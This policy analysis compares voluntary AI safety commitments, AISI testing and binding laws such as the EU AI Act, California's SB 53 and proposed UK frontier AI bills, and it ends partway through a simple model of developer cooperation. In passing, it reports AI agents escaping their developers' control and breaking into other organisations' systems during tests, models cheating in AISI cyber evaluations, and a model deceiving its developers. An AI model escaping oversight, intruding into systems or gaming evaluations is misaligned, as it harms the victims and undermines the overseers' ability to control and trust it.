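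Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that models above its 10²⁵ training threshold belong in this group, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a developer must test the model, including by deliberately looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse it, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the model and the hardware from cyberattack. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these duties. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

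Companies had promised the White House much of this in 2023. Under the Act, an authority can ask them to prove they are doing it. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The Act leaves many details open, such as how thorough an evaluation must be and how many days a company has to report an incident. Independent experts filled in these details in a code of practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

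Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. A company that signs and follows the code has a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties. A company that does not sign must show this by other means and can expect more questions from officials.

The safety chapter is stricter than the Act in some places. It gives signatories five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It also calls for most of them to use outside evaluators, which the Act does not explicitly require.

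OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

At Seoul, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework, but it had not done so by December 2025. The code also requires a framework for any model with systemic risk, but the developer gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Because the code has legal backing, Mistral would find it much harder to ignore the AI Office than a promise made at a summit. The public may learn less, however, because the code does not require a company to publish the full framework.

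### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

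The European Commission's power to evaluate models is the closest equivalent to AISI's work. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can order access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set a deadline, appoint independent experts to do the testing, and make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. By contrast, when AISI tested ChatGPT's safeguards in 2025, OpenAI decided what AISI could see.

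The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate models before release. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to launch a model, and the Commission normally evaluates one only when the company's documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk.

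### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first requests for information about three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

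Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said that the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but that may be the total for both groups.

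Mondaq describes these requests as legally binding, and Euractiv also reports that companies have to answer. But the Commission headed them "Simple request for information", as Mätzler notes, and it would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not replying.

The Commission took a tougher tone in public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss the incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

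OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents about those incidents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

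In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine or a restriction on any frontier model under the Act. But developers have reason to take the threat seriously, because the Commission does fine American companies under other laws. In July 2026 it imposed penalties totalling €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

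### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which would complicate a case against OpenAI or Anthropic because most of the breaches happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the Act. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the incidents as the first test of the new rules. The exemption seems most likely to cover the OpenAI research model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

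The opposing argument is reasonable. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen has also said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The argument is more convincing for a model that the developer also sells in Europe, because the developer already has duties for that model.

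If the lawyers are right, the world's most ambitious AI statute did not cover the most serious incidents of 2026. Officials could still ask about the incidents, but would have to rely largely on what developers and victims chose to disclose.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. How far the EU's rules apply to such models is in dispute.

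SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking the rules in its own framework, so the kind of framework that companies promised at Seoul becomes enforceable. But the developer still writes those rules and may weaken them, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act still allows much less time for reporting incidents than California's law and has higher penalties for repeat violations.

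| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 as passed in 2025 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue over $500 million | Much the same group as in California |
| What they owe | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Published framework, reports on new models, incident reports | Published framework, incident reports |
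| Time to report an incident | Five days for a serious cyber breach, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

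Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. These resemble the outside audit in the White House Accord, but will be legally required. California's 2025 law requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which California's main duties start to apply to a developer, and a far smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit by the state would probably worry them more.

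California's definition of an incident is also narrow. As passed in 2025, the law mostly covers events that kill or injure someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it under this definition would have depended on how officials read the deception clause.

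### From proposal to usable power

Speed is one of the main arguments for acting without a statute, and AISI is the obvious example. In April 2023 Britain announced the taskforce that became AISI, and it founded the institute that November. A fairer measure of speed is the time until AISI first tested an unreleased model, since a body can exist before it does its work.

| Arrangement | First proposed | First usable | Time |
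|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026, when enforcement began | 5 years 3 months |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | About 12 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | About 22 months |
| AISI | April 2023 | November 2023, when founded; first pre-release test by May 2024 | About 6 months; at most 13 months |

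The EU figure somewhat overstates how long the EU took, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament voted for rules on foundation models in June 2023, and counting from that vote, the Act took just over three years. The California figure somewhat understates the time, because state legislators had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September. Counting from that proposal, California took about 23 months. Illinois will take longer to apply its most demanding requirement, audits, the first of which are due more than four years after AISI's founding.

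These dates suggest that legislation is not always too slow. California took about as long to pass a modest transparency law and bring it into force as AISI took to go from an announcement to its first test of an unreleased model. The law allowed California to demand reports and seek penalties, while Britain could examine a model if the company agreed.

### Access compared with AISI's

The Commission has a stronger legal right to inspect models than AISI does, but has had less success in getting them early. In spring 2026 it spent weeks asking for Anthropic's Mythos model without getting it, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing one of its cyber models with the AI Office. Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* cites a person familiar with the plans who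 thought a final decision on Mythos would probably need US government approval.

In June Anthropic agreed in principle to give access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. On 1 July the Commission said the offer had not led to access after the American export order, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. Anthropic had announced the first Mythos model five months earlier, and AISI published its findings on that model within six days.

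The EU did better with OpenAI. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week after its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. But AISI often sees models before they are released.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through negotiation. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission order access, but the Commission has not announced any use of that power. The Next Web presents ENISA's tests as an early example of the Act at work and credits Article 55, which sets out developers' duties and does not include the power to order access. The access agreement came less than six weeks after enforcement began, so the possibility of an order may have helped, but Washington had also lifted its export restrictions by then. The Commission has not explained which mattered more.

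Even an order under Article 92 might not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was not on the EU market. The Commission is also short of staff, as the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, compared with more than 100 technical staff at AISI. It can call on outside experts, and etailment reports that the Commission is building secure environments in which to test models itself.

The American states have no comparable testing programme. California and New York receive documents about models, and Illinois will rely on independent auditors.

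### Delay, cost and outdated rules

Critics of binding rules can point to the EU's record. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It kept the enforcement date for general-purpose models, but those rules had already taken years. In that time AI advanced from chatbots to agents that could break into other companies' systems, and it is uncertain whether the law covers what those agents did in tests.

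Defenders reply that a law can leave the technical details to texts that are easier to change. The Commission can adjust the Act's computing threshold without a new statute, and experts can revise the code of practice. This answers the complaint about outdated thresholds fairly well, but it does not help with the research exemption, which is in the Act itself. If a court reads the exemption broadly, only legislators can narrow it.

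The cost of compliance is a weaker objection for frontier developers than for small companies. The main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with large revenues, and many of these already test their models and publish safety frameworks. Small European firms have more reason to complain, because the Act's basic duties apply to every general-purpose model on the market. The EU's rules also create diplomatic tension. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension.

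Virkkunen's main argument for the Act is that competition tempts companies to release products they have not tested enough. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. A binding rule addresses this better than a promise because it applies to Meta and to Chinese developers in the European market whether or not they sign anything. But the rule will change their behaviour only if they expect the Commission to enforce it. Rost's test of accountability requires "demonstrated enforcement" as well as formal powers, and the Commission has so far only asked questions about frontier models.

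## The British argument over a frontier AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). By December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do this. Two parliamentary committees had called for one that autumn, and OpenAI and Anthropic were asking governments for binding rules.

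### How the promise slipped

Ministers began drafting the bill soon after the election. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) summarises press reports that the bill would make developers' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would bring in the law within a year.

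By February 2025 the bill was behind schedule. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, reports that unnamed Labour sources told The Guardian it would not appear before the summer because ministers wanted to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee, said the committee had asked the science minister whether American criticism of European regulation explained the delay. Kyle, however, said publicly that month that he was confident Trump would not oppose a British law on testing. Anonymous sources are weak evidence of motive, but their explanation fits two other things Britain did that month. It joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit statement, and it removed "safety" from AISI's name.

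The delay continued past that summer and the next. In December 2025 LabourList blamed it on "competing priorities". In June 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes opened a Lords debate by complaining of a "wait-and-see, voluntary and so-called domain-specific approach" (Hansard, 2026).

AI gained more weight in government after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, began attending Cabinet. Burnham later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister at that level and was now very relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. But the policy on legislation hardly changed. Narayan said in August that regulation remained possible. LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI* reports that in September Louise Haigh, in effect Burnham's deputy, spoke of a "solemn duty" to reduce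 the risks, while the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said people should have confidence in the existing safeguards. On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but he put agreement on international principles ahead of a British statute.

The government also had to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers that had called in September for an AI bill. The reply was due on 14 November but came late, after campaigners had complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that they had heard nothing. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government did not commit to a bill, a new oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI, and said it would keep the current framework under review. The reply leaves a law possible but gives developers no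 date by which to expect one.

### The case for waiting

Ministers can fairly argue that Britain already has much of what a statute is meant to provide. AISI tests many frontier models before release, and it would be hard to write a law requiring cooperation as open as OpenAI's in 2025. A government spokesperson responded to the Joint Committee's report by saying that Britain had the best-resourced AI security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*.

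Companies also sometimes delay development without being ordered to. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that, on the day Burnham gave his evidence, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Anthropic chose the length of that delay and can end it at any time, so we can infer little from it about what a less cautious company would do.

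A law written too early could fix the wrong rules in place. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute judged that current frontier models posed only limited cyber, biological and national security risks, which did not yet justify restrictive rules. By April 2026 an Anthropic model could take over a simulated corporate network, so a statute based on the 2024 judgement might have needed rewriting within two years. The science of testing is also unsettled. AISI has found models cheating in its cyber evaluations and does not treat its tests as a pass mark, so Parliament would have trouble turning them into a legal one. But the rapid change in capabilities is also a reason not to wait until the danger is obvious. A bill that ministers started drafting in April 2026 would have come far too late for the agent incidents of that summer.

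The size of the British market is a harder problem to solve, because a developer can keep a product out of Britain. The American request of September 2026 also showed that Washington can interfere with AISI's access to a model whatever British law requires. An international agreement would avoid some of these difficulties, which is the best reason for Burnham's order of priorities.

Existing regulators already deal with many uses of AI, and they know their own fields. The Society for Computers & Law reports that when Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Britain, the competition regulator reminded companies that consumer law applied to such products, and Meta made Muse's terms fairer to British customers. The data protection regulator told the Joint Committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's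 *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. These are good arguments against a new law on contract terms or personal data, but much weaker ones against a law on hacking or biological weapons, because no British regulator can test a model before release or block it.

Ministers also worry about investment. Jackson cites a warning that stricter rules might deter companies such as Google and Meta from expanding in Britain, which is plausible. Jackson also cites a Microsoft report which found that taking five years longer to roll out AI across the economy could cost Britain more than £150 billion. But a bill covering a handful of developers would cause a delay like that only if they withdrew their products for years.

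### "Guardrails for Growth"

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest case for a statute on frontier AI in *Guardrails for Growth*, published in November 2026. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

The committee started with the economy. According to the Society for Computers & Law, it used OECD productivity estimates to calculate that AI could leave the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argued that businesses, especially small ones, will adopt AI more readily if they trust the safeguards, and that Britain could build an export industry in checking AI systems. However, the £400 billion is an estimate of what AI might add, not what safeguards would add. Microsoft's figure likewise doesn't measure what safeguards would cost.

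The evidence from its hearings is more useful. Developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but they use different thresholds for what is unsafe and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can stop staff from raising concerns. The committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards:

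1. The law does not define unacceptable harms or set thresholds for risk.
2. No public body has a statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, containment and companies' internal use of models are insufficient.
5. Developers can deploy a high-risk system without a safety assessment that outsiders have examined.
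6. Developers do not have to report incidents or near misses.
7. No authority has the power to restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment.
8. There are too few safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed.
9. The rules on liability, and the ways for people to get redress, are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The events of 2026 support several items on the list. The fourth, in which the committee asks for safeguards during development, is the most important, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems mostly during tests, before any decision about release. The EU's AI Act may exempt work at that stage, so a British law could cover accidents that the European one might miss. The sixth item's reference to near misses is also well chosen, because it would cover warnings like the one OpenAI had inside its own systems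 days before the attack on Hugging Face.

The committee proposed a regulator separate from AISI to close these gaps. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks the company could not control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A significant change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, which addresses an old complaint that a company may alter a model after it is tested.

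Under this plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence for their decisions, and the regulator would enforce the requirements. At present, developers largely do all three jobs themselves.

The committee's proposals would give Britain good control over what AI companies sell there but rather weak control over what they build. A British regulator could realistically suspend a service for British customers. It could pause training only where it had authority over the company or its computers, which might include some of Google DeepMind's work in London but would exclude most of what American developers do in the United States.

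The committee also disagreed with Burnham about what should come first. It asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency, including cooperation on access and incident reporting, within three months, but insisted that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The committee has the stronger argument, because even if the G20 adopts the Manchester Compact, British officials will still need legal powers to apply it to companies that do not comply voluntarily. A country that already has such powers in law could also show other governments how they work.

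### The human rights committee's wider bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a much broader law. It launched its inquiry in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), cites harms such as fake sexual images of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. Most of these harms do not require a frontier model.

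The committee's main legal complaint does apply to frontier developers. It found that they have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to prevent harm. It wants everyone in the supply chain to carry out checks proportionate to their role and the risk. High-risk systems might need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that a single independent body would monitor the risks, write codes of practice and punish breaches.

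Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, criticised the government for lacking urgency. He said that waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving industry means noticing the growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that an AI act would take time to draft and bring into force, so it could not deal with immediate risks, and that one regulator for every sector might lack the specialist knowledge that healthcare or legal services require. Both objections are stronger against this bill than against the Business Committee's. Parliament would have to settle arguments about facial recognition, data protection and workplace monitoring before this bill's rules on frontier models could take effect. Both committees want "an AI bill", but the Business Committee's is much closer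 to what Labour promised in 2024.

The previous government's 2024 conditions for legislating now look nearly met. AISI knows of no reliable evidence that current safeguards will be adequate for much more capable systems. Some companies have not kept their voluntary promises, as the missing Seoul frameworks showed. The Joint Committee found that regulators lack the power to test a model before its release or to block the release. Only the effect on innovation and competition is still seriously in dispute, and that depends on how Parliament writes the rule.

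### Narrower bills

In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, working with people from industry, universities and campaign groups, proposed a bill that would at first cover only well-resourced developers of highly capable systems. These companies would have to manage risks and report on them, in line with their existing voluntary commitments. The institute advised against copying those commitments straight into a statute, because many would not easily translate into legal requirements. Parliament would set the general duties and leave thresholds, testing methods and terms of access to bodies that could update them.

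That arrangement largely answers the worry that a law would soon be out of date. But developers can learn little about what they will have to do from a bill that leaves so much for later. The paper also left open who would enforce the duties. It concluded that a new regulator might eventually be needed, and that ministers could perhaps hold interim powers.

The institute wanted AISI to have legal independence but no regulatory power. It argued that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had been less effective because it never gained its planned independence. It preferred the model of the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data and has statutory independence but cannot punish anyone, because that power belongs to the data protection regulator. AISI would develop testing methods, help set international standards and support outside evaluators,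 while companies would remain responsible for proving that their models were safe.

Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, concentrated on foreign developers. Their proposals came from a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Britain would rely on credible safety assurances from foreign authorities where it could, so that developers would not face a full examination in every country. It would keep the power to act directly in emergencies against companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. They also suggested offering free evaluations and safety certificates to developers of open-weight models, who have less reason to cooperate with a regulator.

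This is a sensible answer to the small-market problem because it asks less of foreign companies and avoids disputes with their governments unless the danger is serious. But it depends on the foreign authority sharing what it knows, and AISI did not say whether it had seen any American test results for Mythos 5.1. Without those results, a British regulator working under the Oxford plan would have had to treat a new model's release as an emergency. Offering safety certificates would also require AISI to do something it has avoided since it was founded.

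Caputo and colleagues hoped that a good bill would produce a "London Effect" by giving other countries a model to copy. They thought Britain should act quickly because few countries had regulated frontier AI. That opportunity has mostly gone because California and the EU now have rules in force. Britain could still be first with a good rule on accidents during testing, but it can no longer expect other countries to copy its statute just because it exists.

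A smaller step would be to use the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill's 24-hour reporting duty currently falls on the organisation under attack. That duty would have done little about the breaches of 2026, because most victims did not know that an AI agent had entered their systems. Ministers could extend the duty to frontier developers. A company that discovered its agent had broken into a hospital's network would then have to tell the hospital and a British authority within a day.

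The extension would suit a cyber law fairly well, and Parliament could pass it without deciding which risks are unacceptable. But it would not cover everything the Business Committee wants. It would leave out a model that helps someone design a biological weapon, or one that deceives its developers inside a closed test, because neither has attacked a computer network. A duty to report would also not give anyone the power to stop a company from continuing.

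### The bill to ban superintelligence

Some parliamentarians want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is more capable than people at most intellectual work. More than 70 MPs and peers have backed calls for a ban, along with powers to monitor and control such systems, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and*. A backbencher's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill reached Parliament in 2026, and Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes it as the latest of several private members' bills to restrict AI. The Joint Committee also listed the development of very powerful AI among possible prohibitions, but would leave their details to public consultation.

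The bill has little chance of becoming law in this form. Private members' bills rarely pass without the government's support, and the government has not committed to any AI bill. A ban would also be difficult to apply. Developers do not know in advance exactly what a training run will produce, so officials would have to forbid something they can measure, such as computing power or the degree to which AI systems conduct their own research. A limit that applied only in Britain would move the work elsewhere. Supporters know this, and LabourList presents a domestic ban as a step towards an international one. The bill's monitoring powers may be more practical, because a government would need them to enforce almost any limit on development.

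### Would legal powers cost AISI the companies' trust?

Nearly everyone in this argument wants AISI to keep its access to unreleased models. They disagree about who should have the power to punish developers and how closely that body should be tied to the testers.

| Proposal | Companies covered | AISI's role | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Committee, 2026 | Developers of designated high-risk systems | Technical evidence for ministers | A new regulator, separate from AISI |
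| Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026 | Everyone in the AI supply chain, according to risk | Testing, on a statutory basis | A single new body for AI |
| Tony Blair Institute, 2024 | Well-resourced developers of highly capable systems | Independent technical body | Existing regulators, perhaps a new one later |
| Caputo and colleagues, 2024 | Frontier developers, including foreign ones | Arm's-length scientific body | Left open |
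| LabourList, 2025 | Developers of the most powerful systems | Regulator | AISI |

The Tony Blair Institute warned that becoming a regulator would undermine AISI's position as a trusted technical body. When OpenAI gave AISI models with some protections removed, its engineers were inviting testers to find faults. If each fault could lead to a fine or a ban, OpenAI's lawyers would want to approve everything the engineers handed over. The company might then supply only what the law required, leaving AISI with less information despite its stronger legal right to it. AISI might also find it harder to recruit people from the developers.

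The evidence for this is weaker than the argument implies. Even without a statute, trust did not get AISI access to every model, as the releases of Claude 3 and Mythos 5.1 showed. Developers also cooperate with governments that can penalise them. In spring 2026, OpenAI shared a cyber model with the European AI Office, which was about to gain the power to fine the company.

The EU's experience can also support the other side. Its officials generally see models later than AISI does, as one would expect if companies were more guarded with an enforcer. But the delays may have had other causes, including the American export order, so it is impossible to tell from this one case how much the Commission's legal powers contributed.

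AISI also offers developers expertise as well as trust, and a statute would not make that expertise less useful. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory safety requirements, including independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI may hope that expensive rules would burden its smaller rivals more, but having asked for independent assessment to be required by law, it cannot easily claim that a British assessor would make cooperation impossible.

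Putting enforcement in a separate regulator, as the Business Committee proposes, would remove the most direct threat to AISI's relationships, but not the whole problem, because the regulator would want to know what AISI had found. The Tony Blair Institute's plan has the same weakness. It would keep AISI out of regulation to protect its trusted position, but let it pass information to other regulators so that they could hold developers to their safety commitments. A company that feared punishment would then be just as careful with AISI as with the regulators themselves.

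Parliament could reduce that risk by deciding in advance which findings AISI must pass on. AISI could keep a flaw confidential if the developer fixed it promptly, but would have to tell the regulator if a model had a severe capability and the developer refused to add adequate safeguards. The change would be modest, since AISI's founding remit already has it inform the rest of government about dangerous capabilities. For routine enforcement, the regulator could use the independent evaluators that the committee wants developers to admit, and leave AISI's voluntary work alone.

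A legal right of access for AISI is harder to judge. It would help when a company is reluctant, and it could set a minimum that developers exceed when they want AISI's help. But developers might instead provide only the minimum. In the safest version, the regulator would hold the right and use it only after a developer had refused a reasonable request, so that AISI's staff could keep working with willing companies as they do now.

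Compulsory incident reporting would hardly threaten AISI's access. Developers would report what their own agents had done outside government tests, and the reports could go to an office other than AISI. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome such a duty. Ministers worried about losing AISI's access could therefore legislate on incidents first and leave the power to prohibit a model for a later bill.

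## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Ministers who put off a frontier AI bill are counting on developers to keep cooperating without one. The table compares five voluntary arrangements with two statutes and an order under existing American law, as they stood in December 2026.

| Case | Lever | What developers gained | Who checked | What followed a breach | Who could end it | How long it lasted |
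|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Convening, public promise | Good publicity | Academics and journalists | Low scores in a study | Each company | Since July 2023 |
| Seoul commitments | Summit, public promise | Good publicity, control of their own thresholds | METR and other outside groups | Criticism | Each company | Since May 2024 |
| AISI's testing | Testing by agreement | Expert testers, classified knowledge | AISI | Press reports, questions from MPs | Each developer, and in practice Washington | First pre-release test by May 2024, still running |
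| White House Accord | Convening, public promise | Good publicity, perhaps a milder law | Auditors and the company's own board | No penalty in the text | Each company | Since September 2026 |
| US demand for incident reports | Pressure from the home government | Better relations with that government | The president's task force | No stated penalty | The administration | Since October 2026 |
| Export order against Anthropic | Existing law | Nothing | US officials | No breach, since Anthropic complied | The administration | 18 days in June 2026 |
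| EU AI Act | Statute | Access to the EU market | The Commission's AI Office | Questions so far, with fines and recalls possible | EU legislators | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Statute | Little beyond what they had | State officials | Penalties of up to $1 million possible | State legislators | Since January 2026 |

A company could leave any of the first four arrangements without breaking the law, yet all four have survived. Their survival is weak evidence of success, because most of the promises put little burden on the companies. The most burdensome, Anthropic's pledge to pause, lasted two years and five months, and the company dropped it before having to act on it.

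AISI's testing is the main exception. Developers have gradually shown the institute more, although this takes up their engineers' time and exposes their mistakes. AISI probably gets this cooperation because it gives developers something useful in return, whereas a company that publishes a stricter safety framework mostly gets good publicity.

Apart from AISI, governments did little of the checking themselves, and AISI examines models, not whether companies keep their promises. Rost rates several kinds of AI oversight against six requirements drawn from political theory. He rates AISI "adequate" on accountability, because it publishes evaluations and answers to Parliament, but "failing" on the power to correct or halt an AI system. Companies' voluntary commitments fail four of the six requirements. These are one researcher's judgements, and Rost accepts that he can't tell whether oversight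 is weak because the models are so capable or because the companies designed it that way.

No government has punished a developer for breaking a voluntary promise, and the AI Act has not yet led to a fine on a frontier developer either. The quickest result came from the United States, which has no federal frontier AI statute. Anthropic obeyed the export order at once, and it also appears to have complied with September's request, which had no legal force. Two episodes are weak evidence, but they suggest that compliance depends less on whether a government has a statute than on how much the developer would lose by offending it.

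### A simple model of cooperation

Suppose a government asks a developer for early access to a model. The developer weighs five things:

- b, the benefit of cooperating, such as expert testing or a better reputation;
- p, the amount by which refusing would raise the chance of a new law;
- L, the cost of that law to the developer;
- c, the cost of cooperating, such as staff time or a delayed release;
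- h, any penalty that its home government would impose on it for cooperating.

The developer cooperates if

b + pL ≥ c + h

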